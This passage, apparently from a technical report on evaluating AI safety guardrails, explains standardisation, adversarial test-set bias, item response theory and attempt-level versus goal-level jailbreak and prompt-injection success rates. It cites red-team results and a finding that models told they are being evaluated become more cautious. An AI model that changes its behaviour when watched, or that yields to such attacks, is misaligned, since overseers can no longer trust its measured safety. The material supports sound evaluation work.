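Real test sets differ in their mix of easy and hard cases. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) notes that WildGuardMix, a public dataset, contains more adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks and role-play, than Aegis 2.0, whose prompts are simpler. Catch rates from the two datasets should not be compared without some adjustment.

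### Standardisation

The calculation above is called direct standardisation. Divide the harmful cases into groups, or strata, such as easy and hard. Let $c_k$ be the classifier's catch rate in stratum $k$, and choose a weight $w_k$ for each stratum so that the weights add up to 1. The standardised catch rate is

$$c_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{n_k}},$$

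where $n_k$ is the number of cases in the stratum and the standard error assumes independent cases. Every classifier must get the same weights. The method also works for false-positive rates, with strata of harmless cases. The previous section used it to calculate what LADE's overall false-positive rate would be with different proportions of legal, medical and security questions.

Standardised rates are often less precise than raw ones. With equal weights, A's rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 0.9 for its raw rate, because half the weight now falls on only 100 hard cases. A's 1,000 cases give about the same precision as 312 cases drawn from an equal mix. B's lead of 6.5 points has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 11.8 points, which is still evidence that B performs better.

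Standardisation gives a fair comparison only under three conditions.

**Each classifier needs results in every stratum that has a positive weight, and the testers must define the strata in the same way.** If A had never faced a hard case, its catch rate on an equal mix could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, and narrowing this range would require further assumptions. Further assumptions would also be needed if one tester counted role-play prompts as hard and another counted them as easy.

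**Each stratum must contain enough cases.** If A had caught five of ten hard cases, the Wilson interval for its catch rate on them would run from 24% to 76%. Testers can combine small strata, but this may mix easy and hard cases again.

**Cases within each stratum must be similarly difficult.** Suppose two identical classifiers each catch 80% of old jailbreaks and 40% of new ones, and the testers put both kinds in a single "hard" stratum. If old jailbreaks make up 75% of the first classifier's hard cases and 25% of the second's, the first will catch 70% of its hard cases and the second 50%. Standardising by "easy" and "hard" would not remove this 20-point difference.

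Difficulty often has several sources, as medical research also shows. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed smear tests from 1,781 women. The tests caught 93% of cervical lesions in women whom doctors had referred after an abnormal result, and 70% in women who came for routine screening. Severity may not explain the whole gap, because the pathologists who read the smears knew the context and clinical history. They also flagged 40% of the healthy women in the referred group, compared with 6% in the screening group, so they may have been more willing to flag a referred patient. When other pathologists read the smears without that information, the catch rates were closer, at 89% and 75%, and the false-positive rate for referred women fell to 23%.

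Smoking and education also seemed to affect the accuracy of the smear test, but these effects disappeared when Elie and Coste accounted for age, study setting and infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer. A tester who stratified only by smoking and education would have missed the factors that mattered most.

Strata quickly become too small as features are added. Five attack techniques, four topics and three languages give 60 strata, so a test of 1,000 harmful cases would average about 17 per stratum. Elie and Coste instead use logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature from all the cases at once. This requires fewer cases, but the result depends on assumptions about how the effects combine. The next section covers another option, estimating the difficulty of each case from the results of many classifiers.

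### The weights can decide the winner

In the reversal example, B is better in both strata, so it wins whatever the weights. Often each classifier is better at something. Suppose that A still catches 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, but B now catches 90% and 60%:

| Share of hard cases | A's catch rate | B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 87% |
| 33.3% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 75% |
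| 80% | 59% | 66% |

B wins once more than a third of the cases are hard. In general, if A leads by $d_E$ points on easy cases and B leads by $d_H$ points on hard ones, B wins when the share of hard cases exceeds

$$h^* = \frac{d_E}{d_E + d_H} = \frac{5}{5+10} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Publishing $h^*$ is more useful than publishing one standardised score, because readers only have to decide whether hard cases make up more or less than a third of the harmful requests they expect. But $h^*$ is an estimate. If each classifier had been tested on only 100 hard cases, drawn separately, the standard error of B's 10-point lead would be 7 points. The data would then be compatible with A being better on both easy and hard cases, in which case there would be no crossing point.

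The best weights for a deployment decision are the shares of each kind of harmful request in the operator's own traffic. Operators seldom know these shares, because the hardest attacks are the ones they are least likely to notice. The shares can also change, since attackers who find that blatant requests fail will probably try something else. An operator who expects determined attackers should therefore give hard cases more weight than their current share of traffic, or use the catch rate from the stratum where it is lowest.

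Weights can also reflect how much damage each kind of case would do. The result is then closer to the expected cost from the section on prevalence, and is no longer a catch rate for any population of requests. Either choice of weights can be reasonable, but testers should make it before they see the results, as with a reference prevalence.

Averages over several benchmarks have weights too, even if nobody chose them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents the guardrail LLaDA-Guard, compares guardrails by their average rank across datasets. This gives every dataset the same weight and ignores the size of each lead. If one classifier beats another by one point on two datasets and loses by 30 points on a third, it gets the better average rank (1.33 versus 1.67), even though its average score is more than 9 points lower.

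A simple check is to remove one dataset at a time and see whether the ranking changes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) does this for five content moderators and seven benchmarks. It also draws smaller random samples from each benchmark and finds that 50 items per benchmark reproduce the full macro F1 ranking in 92% of draws. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which items happen to be drawn, but it doesn't test the effect of weighting the benchmarks differently, because every sample contains the same seven benchmarks in equal numbers.

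### Hard cases collected from one classifier's failures

Testers often look for hard cases by running a classifier and keeping the prompts it misses. The resulting test is hard but unfair to that classifier. Suppose classifiers A and B are equally good, each missing 100 of the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and 60 of those misses are shared. On a test made up of A's 100 misses, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. On B's misses, the scores are reversed. OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which attacker models developed against earlier GPT models, has a milder form of this bias.

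Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias in language-understanding tests. They used a procedure called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on an "adversary" model's internal representations and removes the test examples that these classifiers usually get right. It repeats this until few examples are left to remove. Phang and colleagues applied AFLite to four datasets with 18 adversaries, then tested versions of the same 18 models on the remaining examples.

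The filtered tests were harder. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models depended on the adversary. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model dropped in the ranking, usually by several places. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which stayed at the bottom.

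Not all of the changes in ranking show unfairness. Phang and colleagues point out that on two of the datasets, filtering with strong adversaries left all models scoring between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can change a model's rank. The consistent disadvantage for models related to the adversary is better evidence of bias, because random noise would move some of them up in the rankings.

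Filtering also selected examples on which human annotators disagreed. The same can easily happen in a safety test. Suppose testers label 1,000 prompts as harmful, but 20 of them are really harmless. A classifier catches 95% of the 980 harmful prompts and correctly passes the other 20. Of its 69 apparent misses, 20 (29%) are labelling errors, compared with 2% of the original set. A test built from these misses would count correct answers on those 20 prompts as errors.

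Phang and colleagues also examined tests made of examples that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such test, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, the targeted model, scored markedly worse than guessing. This evidence is weaker because only two of the targeted models were among those tested. Most of the 18 models are also of an older type that processes text without generating it, so the size of the effect may differ for current guardrails.

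*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), a position paper by Bowman and Dahl, raises a related objection. A new model can top an adversarial ranking while making as many errors as the adversary, provided they are different errors, because the test leaves out the examples that would expose them. Bowman and Dahl argue that researchers can fix the problems with ordinary benchmarks directly, without adversarial filtering. Bowman was also one of Phang's co-authors.

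*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform where people write examples to fool a model, defends the approach, suggesting that adversarial tests may stay useful longer than ordinary ones. It recommends collecting examples with the best available models, preferably several different ones, and testing on both adversarial and ordinary data. This advice leaves little disagreement between the two sides. Adversarial cases help find weaknesses, but a ranking needs cases that don't depend on one competitor's errors.

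One way to reduce the bias is to remove only the cases that every classifier in the comparison gets right. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) does this for cases that all tested models answer correctly with very high confidence. In the example with A and B, removing every prompt that both caught would leave 140 prompts. A and B would each catch 40 of those, so they would still be tied. This filtering never changes the order by catch rate, but it exaggerates the gaps. If A catches 920 of 1,000 cases and B catches 900, removing 700 that both caught turns a lead of 2 percentage points into one of almost 7.

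The method is fair only to the classifiers used for the filtering. Suppose a third classifier, C, also misses 100 of the 1,000 prompts, but only 50 of its misses are among the remaining 140. C would catch 90 of those 140 prompts, or 64%, compared with 29% for A and B, although all three catch 90% of the full set. Bowman and Dahl describe this problem.

Strata can introduce the same bias. *ExpGuard* (2026), a guardrail for specialised fields such as medicine and law, uses four existing guardrails to describe how difficult its dataset is. It counts a case as easy if all four get it right, medium if one or two fail, and hard if three or four fail. It rates 14.4% of its test prompts as hard. These strata are fine as a description, but in a ranking, the four guardrails would have a perfect score on easy cases by definition, and a new guardrail could only match it or do worse. On the hard cases,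 the new guardrail would have the advantage.

Sreedhar and colleagues measure difficulty by running a single guardrail four times on each training example. They count an example as difficult if the guardrail is right two or three times, and it is right all four times on 85% of examples. They use the difficult examples for further training, where fairness between guardrails is not an issue. For comparing classifiers, it would be better to define difficulty by features such as attack technique, or by the results of classifiers that are not being compared.

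Testers can also check for the bias afterwards, but this requires many models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, checked whether the models that helped to filter its questions gained an advantage. An analysis of paired differences found a significant effect (p < 0.001), but a comparison of 15 models with three others found no significant effect (p = 0.30). *JMedEthicBench* considers the second analysis more appropriate because it treats each model as one observation, which avoids inflating the significance. But with only three models in one group, that analysis could have missed a fairly large bias.

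### Adjusting scores or refusing to rank them

A stricter approach is never to rank scores from different test sets. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, enforces this rule in its guardrail software. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the software's documentation, every score belongs to a "comparison cohort", and two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label conversion rule, metric, policy for setting the threshold and testing software. The software groups scores by cohort and never ranks them across cohorts. For example, it won't rank results from two editions of ToxicChat in one column, or rank an F1 score at the best possible threshold against one at a threshold of 0.5.

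This rule would have prevented the misleading comparison of A with B, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which cases are hard. It also guards against differences that a tester might not think to adjust for, such as a change in the labels between two versions of a dataset. Standardisation can give an answer that looks precise but is wrong because the strata left out something important.

Requiring classifiers to be compared on the same cases rules out many comparisons, because a developer may have withdrawn an old classifier or a tester may be unable to share dangerous prompts. If both tests used the same strata and published the counts, a standardised comparison is better than none, and much better than comparing the raw rates. Published results rarely meet these conditions, so requiring the same cases is a sensible default for a public leaderboard.

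A shared cohort, however, makes the comparison fair only for that dataset's mix of cases, so an operator with a different mix of requests would need the results by stratum to work out which classifier suits it better.

Classifiers in the same cohort may also differ in whether they were trained on the test data. Mozilla.ai's records include a separate warning for this contamination, and its example is a Deepset classifier that was trained on the test dataset. But the warning is not part of the definition of a cohort, so that classifier's score could still be in the same column as the score of one that wasn't trained on the data.

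## Estimating difficulty from the results themselves

Sorting cases into easy and hard by hand only works if the sorter knows which cases are hard for classifiers, and people may not know this. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the agency's summary of the report by Keller and colleagues, reports that on a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

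The alternative is to infer difficulty from the results. If most classifiers miss a case, it is probably hard, and a classifier that catches it deserves more credit. Item response theory (IRT) turns this idea into a statistical model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed IRT to separate a person's ability from the test's difficulty. AI testers face the same problem. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's average score on part of a benchmark often reflects how hard that part is.

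### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT gives each classifier an ability $\theta$ and each case a difficulty $b$, both on the same scale. Take harmful cases only for now, so that a correct result is a catch. In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, the chance of a catch depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

$$P(\text{catch}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

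A classifier has a 50% chance of catching a case whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance is 73% if the case is one unit easier and 27% if it is one unit harder. If a classifier catches a share $c$ of cases that all have difficulty $b$, its ability is $b + \ln(c/(1-c))$.

Suppose classifier A catches 80% of cases of difficulty −1, and classifier B catches 60% of cases of difficulty +1. A's ability is −1 + ln 4, or about 0.39, and B's is 1 + ln 1.5, or about 1.41. The model then predicts how each would do on cases it never faced:

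| | Ability | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 80% (observed) | 60% | 35% |
| B | 1.41 | 92% | 80% | 60% (observed) |

B is the better classifier at every level of difficulty, even though A's raw catch rate is 20 points higher. An operator who expects equal numbers of the easiest and hardest cases can average each classifier's predictions for the two, which gives 58% for A and 76% for B. This is standardisation by strata, with the model predicting A's missing results on hard cases and B's on easy ones.

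The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each case, which describes how sharply the case separates good classifiers from bad ones:

$$P(\text{catch}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

Suppose two classifiers with abilities of 1 and −1 face a case of difficulty 0. If the case has a discrimination of 2, their chances of catching it are 88% and 12%. If the discrimination is 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so the result is much weaker evidence of which classifier is better.

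Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and discriminations beforehand, so the software searches for the combination of values that makes the observed table of catches and misses most probable. It skips any pair of classifier and case that nobody tested. If every classifier faced the same cases, the one-parameter model ranks the classifiers in the same order as their catch rates.

### Linking classifiers that faced different cases

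The example took the difficulties of −1 and +1 as given. If each classifier had faced only its own cases, no analysis could have found these difficulties. B's cases might instead have a difficulty of −1, and B an ability of −0.59. The model would still predict that B catches 60% of its cases, as observed, but A would be the better classifier. Adding the same number to B's ability and to the difficulty of all its cases never changes a prediction, so testing more cases of the same kind would not help.

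Something has to link the two sets of results. A and B could share some test cases, which would show their relative ability and put their other cases on the same scale. Alternatively, other systems could be tested on both sets. Suppose classifier C catches 73% of A's cases and 27% of B's. In the one-parameter model, this means B's cases are two units harder than A's. Placing zero halfway between the sets gives the difficulties in the example.

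The link through C has its own margin of error. Suppose A and B each faced a different set of 100 cases, C faced all 200, and all cases within a set are equally difficult. The 95% interval for B's lead of 1.02 units runs from about 0.1 to 1.9. Testing A and B on thousands more cases would narrow it only to about 0.4 to 1.6 unless C faced more cases too.

Each set must also be as hard for C as it is for other classifiers. If C had been trained on some of A's cases and caught 90% of A's set instead of 73%, that set would look 1.2 units easier than it is, and B's lead would grow from 1.0 to 2.2. Using several linking classifiers with different training data makes this error less likely.

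*Subset connectedness*, from the makers of the testing software Winsteps, explains that when a dataset falls into disconnected parts, the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, and only measures within the same part are directly comparable. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* recommends analysing the first results as they arrive, while there is still time to fix a gap. Once testing is over, the analyst can only impose a constraint, such as assuming that both sets are equally hard on average. For A and B, that assumption would bring back the raw comparison that IRT was supposed to correct.

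Some software treats the two test sets as equally hard on average, without a warning to the user. Programs often add priors, which are mild assumptions that abilities and difficulties lie near zero. If nothing links A's many cases to B's, the priors alone pull both sets towards the same average difficulty, so the estimated abilities fall in the same order as the raw catch rates.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this kind of link on a large scale. They had 1,324 scores for 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. To ensure enough overlap, they dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Shifting or stretching all the numbers together fits the data equally well, so they fixed the scale's zero and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

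Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. The same could happen with a new set of attacks that almost every classifier misses. The results would show that the attacks are hard but wouldn't show how hard they are.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested IRT on simulated data with known abilities. In one simulation, eight security products faced six types of attack, ranging from port scans to attacks by nation states, and a third of the product–attack pairs were missing. Ranking the products by average detection rate put the third-best product first and gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 means the same order. IRT recovered the true order. In another simulation, which had no missing pairs, both methods got the order right.

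These conditions are close to ideal for IRT, because Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model that was then fitted to the data. Real classifiers may not follow the model as closely.

### Two studies of safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 fit the two-parameter model to real safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 language models to 5,255 prompts in eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three cover truthfulness, harm that depends on context, and harmless requests that look harmful.

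Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. Both studies fitted a separate statistical model to each benchmark and counted a response as correct if the benchmark rewards it.

In Spagliardi and colleagues' results, the ranking by estimated ability was almost the same as the ranking by raw score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. They argue that ability is still useful where raw scores bunch together at the top. On one benchmark of 1,000 attacks, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This spread is less informative than it looks because IRT stretches the scale between high scores without adding any data. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1, and one more unsafe response would noticeably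 lower the top model's estimated ability.

"Ability" can also be a misleading name. One of the six benchmarks, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and the study counts a correct answer as unsafe. A model that knows very little biology could therefore get a high safety ability on it.

### Choosing test cases adaptively

Once the difficulties are known, a tester no longer has to run every case. In adaptive testing, the software starts with a guess at the system's ability, picks the case that would be most informative at that ability, updates the estimate with the result, and repeats. It measures how informative a case is by its Fisher information,

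$$I = a^2 P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the predicted chance of a correct result. Information is highest when $P$ is 50%. A case that a classifier has a 99% chance of catching provides only about 1/25 as much, if the discrimination is the same.

An adaptive test gives different systems different cases by design. If the pool has enough suitable cases, good and bad classifiers will both catch about half of the cases they are given, so only their estimated abilities can be meaningfully compared, not their raw catch rates.

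Choosing test cases adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed to rank models. Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at a time, estimated the cases' difficulties and discriminations from the remaining models, and checked how well a short test reproduced the ranking of the ten by their full scores. On AIR-Bench 2024, a test of compliance with regulations and company policies, six adaptively chosen cases out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random cases.

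Even with a correlation of 0.91, a ranking can contain quite a few mistakes. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on in a ranking of ten models gives a correlation of 0.94, although every model is in the wrong place. Six cases can be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank two classifiers of similar quality.

The advantage over random selection also disappears as the test gets longer, and on some benchmarks it never appears:

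- On AIR-Bench, random selection caught up at about 50 cases. The benchmark has few cases with high discrimination, and the adaptive method soon runs out of them.
- On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 17 adaptively chosen cases gave a correlation of 0.90 and 17 random ones gave 0.92.
- On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. The adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000. One possible reason is that the study had only 29 models for this benchmark, so after setting ten aside it had to estimate the properties of each question from 19 results.

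Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had many more models and found that choosing prompts adaptively helped on HarmBench, though they mainly measured the error in the predicted score rather than in the ranking. Ten adaptively chosen prompts predicted the full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

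Testers can save effort by using IRT to choose one short, fixed test for all classifiers. A fixed test usually needs somewhat more cases than one tailored to each classifier to reach the same accuracy, but paired methods still work because every classifier faces the same cases.

### One ability or several

Both formulas use a single number to describe how good a system is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one number is enough, using the 134 models with complete results. They applied factor analysis to each model's eight abilities, one per benchmark, to see how few underlying factors could account for the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors and others three, but all of them rejected a single factor.

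The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so a model's results on one do little to predict its results on the other.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 61 configurations of language models on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, and found one dominant factor, more than seven times as large as the next. This is probably because MultiJail consists almost entirely of requests that a model should refuse. A test that always rewards refusal can't show that refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are different skills. On a second dataset, however, the largest factor was only about 3.3 times as large as the next.

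Because the model gives each classifier a single ability, the classifier with the higher ability has the better chance of catching each case, as long as discriminations are positive. The model therefore can't represent a classifier that is better on blatant requests but worse on disguised ones, as in one of the previous section's examples. One classifier would rank higher overall, and the results wouldn't show the share of hard cases at which the ranking changes.

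Testers can check for this by comparing the predicted and observed catch rates for each kind of case. For example, a guardrail that catches far fewer role-play prompts than predicted has a weakness that its overall ability doesn't show. Ho and colleagues made a similar check on their benchmarks. Several of Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's showed the reverse pattern.

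A related assumption is that a case is equally difficult for all systems of the same ability. Zhang and colleagues found many exceptions when the same prompt appeared in different languages. In one translation, for example, a request to "hot-wire a car" became a request to warm it. They therefore extended the two-parameter model to

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(a_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (b_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

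for model $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$. Here $\delta_{jL}$ is the model's extra strength or weakness in that language, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language.

The added terms create a new linking problem, because the same results could arise if a language is harder overall or if the chosen prompts all happen to be harder in it. To address this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and kept $\tau_{iL}$ close to zero for them. Shared cases that link two classifiers also need a difficulty that is stable from one classifier to the other, so a case from one classifier's training data makes a poor anchor.

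### When strictness looks like ability

An ability estimate fitted only to harmful cases rises whenever a classifier flags more cases, even if it hasn't become better at recognising harm. The classifier from the first section shows this at its three thresholds if all cases have a difficulty of 0. For harmless cases, the correct result is to let the case through.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Ability on harmful cases | Ability on harmless cases |
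|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 0.41 | 3.89 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Low | 95% | 30% | 2.94 | 0.85 |

Lowering the threshold raised ability on harmful cases by 2.5 units, more than twice B's lead over A in the earlier example. A rule that flags everything would have infinite ability on harmful cases.

Language models show the same trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. When they fitted a single "safety ability" to the prompts of all eight benchmarks together, good results on HarmBench raised it strongly and good results on OR-Bench-Hard lowered it, so it largely measured strictness. The correlations are well short of −1, though, so some models do better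 than others on both.

Strictness can easily be raised. In another of their experiments, they told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. When this instruction applied to every prompt, estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units, although the models themselves had not changed.

A standard check on whether a model's responses fit its estimated ability looks for improbable patterns, such as failing easy cases while passing hard ones. With its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check flagged only 35% of the runs with uniform caution, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks much like a more able one.

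Harmless prompts in a supposedly harmful test set make the problem worse. A language model used by Zhang and colleagues rated 45 of the 315 prompts in MultiJail as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using your credit card details, and a model that refuses to answer it gets credit for safety.

The simplest remedy for a classifier with an adjustable threshold is to match false-positive rates first and then fit abilities to the harmful cases. If the threshold is fixed, the tester can fit both kinds of case together and give each classifier two numbers, a separation $\theta$ and a strictness $s$:

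$$P(\text{flag a harmful case}) = \sigma(\theta + s - b), \qquad P(\text{pass a harmless case}) = \sigma(\theta - s - b).$$

Greater strictness improves results on harmful cases and worsens them on harmless ones, while greater separation improves both. Across the three thresholds in the table, separation is fairly stable (2.15, 1.79 and 1.90), while strictness rises from −1.74 to −0.41 and then 1.05. Separation still varies somewhat because ROC curves, real or invented, rarely follow the formula exactly. Using both strictness and separation to describe a classifier is a simple case of multidimensional IRT, which gives each system several abilities instead of one.

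Like AUC, separation doesn't reflect the threshold in use, so an operator who can't change the threshold needs to check strictness too.

Reversing the benchmarks that point the other way before combining them does not solve the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing its harmless requests raised the score. After the reversal, 25 adaptively chosen prompts reproduced the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But this combined score measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would rank first. For choosing a safeguard, their other advice is better, which is to report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

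### Applying the method to classifiers

Both studies of safety benchmarks are about language models that answer requests, not stand-alone classifiers. The only guard model among Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models is Meta's Llama Guard 4. The formulas apply to classifiers unchanged, since they use only a table of right and wrong results. The problem of strictness also applies, because moving a classifier's threshold has the same effect as changing how cautious a language model is.

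Difficulties estimated from chat models do not carry over to classifiers, because a prompt that tricks most chat models into answering might be easy for a classifier that only has to recognise it as harmful. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that even among language models, difficulty and discrimination depend on which models were tested. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they left one developer's models out of the fit and then predicted those models' results. The average result for each prompt and language predicted them slightly better than IRT did, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.834.

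The main practical obstacle is the small number of classifiers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and selected the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. Without priors, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Young's guardrail study covered ten classifiers, and Harsh and colleagues covered 14. With so few results per case, estimates of discrimination would be mostly noise.

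The one-parameter model is therefore the safer choice for most guardrail comparisons, even though cases differ in discrimination. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, formal tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but the one-parameter model scored better on seven of them under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

A mixed model can also help when results are scarce. It treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary, so a case with few results gets a difficulty close to the average unless those results are strong evidence that it is easier or harder. The model can also include known features of the cases, such as attack technique or language, which lets a tester combine hand-made strata with difficulties estimated from the results.

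NIST recommends considering mixed models for AI evaluation generally, after trying them on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals than simpler methods for what NIST calls generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions a benchmark represents. This precision depends on additional assumptions, though mixed models provide some ways to check them. NIST also notes that two language models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalised accuracy. An operator choosing a classifier for future traffic usually needs the generalised figure.

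## Different numbers of attempts at the same goal

So far, each harmful case has been a single attempt. But an attacker who fails can usually try again, and tests differ in how many attempts they allow. The same classifier will look worse if attackers get 20 attempts at each goal instead of one.

Attempt-level and goal-level success rates are easy to confuse. The first is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, and the second is the share of harmful goals that attackers reach at least once. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 5%. The goal-level rate is 100% if each goal has one success, but only 10% if all ten successes are for the same goal.

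Both rates are called "attack success rate", although the published figures that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss are usually shares of goals. The common label "Top-1" is also ambiguous. Some papers use it for the share of goals that at least one attack reaches, and others for the success rate of the best attack. If one attack reaches four of ten goals and another reaches three of the other six, the first definition gives 70% and the second gives 40%.

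### From one attempt to many

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a classifier catches 95% of attempts, $p$ is 5%, and the chance that 20 attempts all fail is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. An attacker who makes 20 attempts therefore reaches the goal 64% of the time.

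The formula applies to one goal at a time, and goals usually differ in risk. The table shows the goal-level rate for three invented safeguards that all have an attempt-level rate of 5%.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 5% chance per attempt | Half of the goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% of goals always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
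| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

The first and last safeguards are the two extremes. If the average chance per attempt is $\bar p$, the goal-level rate after $k$ independent attempts lies between $\bar p$ and $1-(1-\bar p)^k$. It is highest when the risk is spread evenly across goals, because extra risk per attempt raises a goal's overall chance by less if the goal already has some risk. With 20 attempts, raising a goal's chance per attempt from 0 to 5% makes the attacker 64 percentage points more likely to reach it, while raising it from 5% to 10% adds 24 points.

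The same limits apply when estimating a per-attempt success rate from a goal-level rate. The first section mentioned an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra over 15 attempts per scenario. That figure alone is compatible with an average per-attempt success rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each test scenario. With the model reasoning before it acted and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding tests and 0.54% in tests where the model used a computer's graphical interface. The coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, but the computer-use successes all came from one of 14. If attempts had been equally likely to succeed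 in every scenario, about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios and 9 of the 14 computer-use scenarios would have had at least one success.

Some scenarios may be much easier to attack than others. The attacker may also have repeated an attack once it worked, which would add successes without reaching new goals. One scenario in 14 is weak evidence about computer use in general, since the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 31%.

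The two rates sometimes move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes that check incoming material for injected instructions, the attempt-level rate against Claude Mythos 5 in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a report with only one of the rates would have made the probes look either slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

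### The best of 392 responses against one

The case study by Chouldechova and colleagues starts from Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreak methods, Generation Exploitation and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). The published success rates against the language model Llama 2 13B Chat were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. The same classifier judged both methods, but Generation Exploitation had many more attempts at each prompt. Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses per prompt for it, eight at each of 49 model settings, and judged the most promising one. For GCG, they judged a single response.

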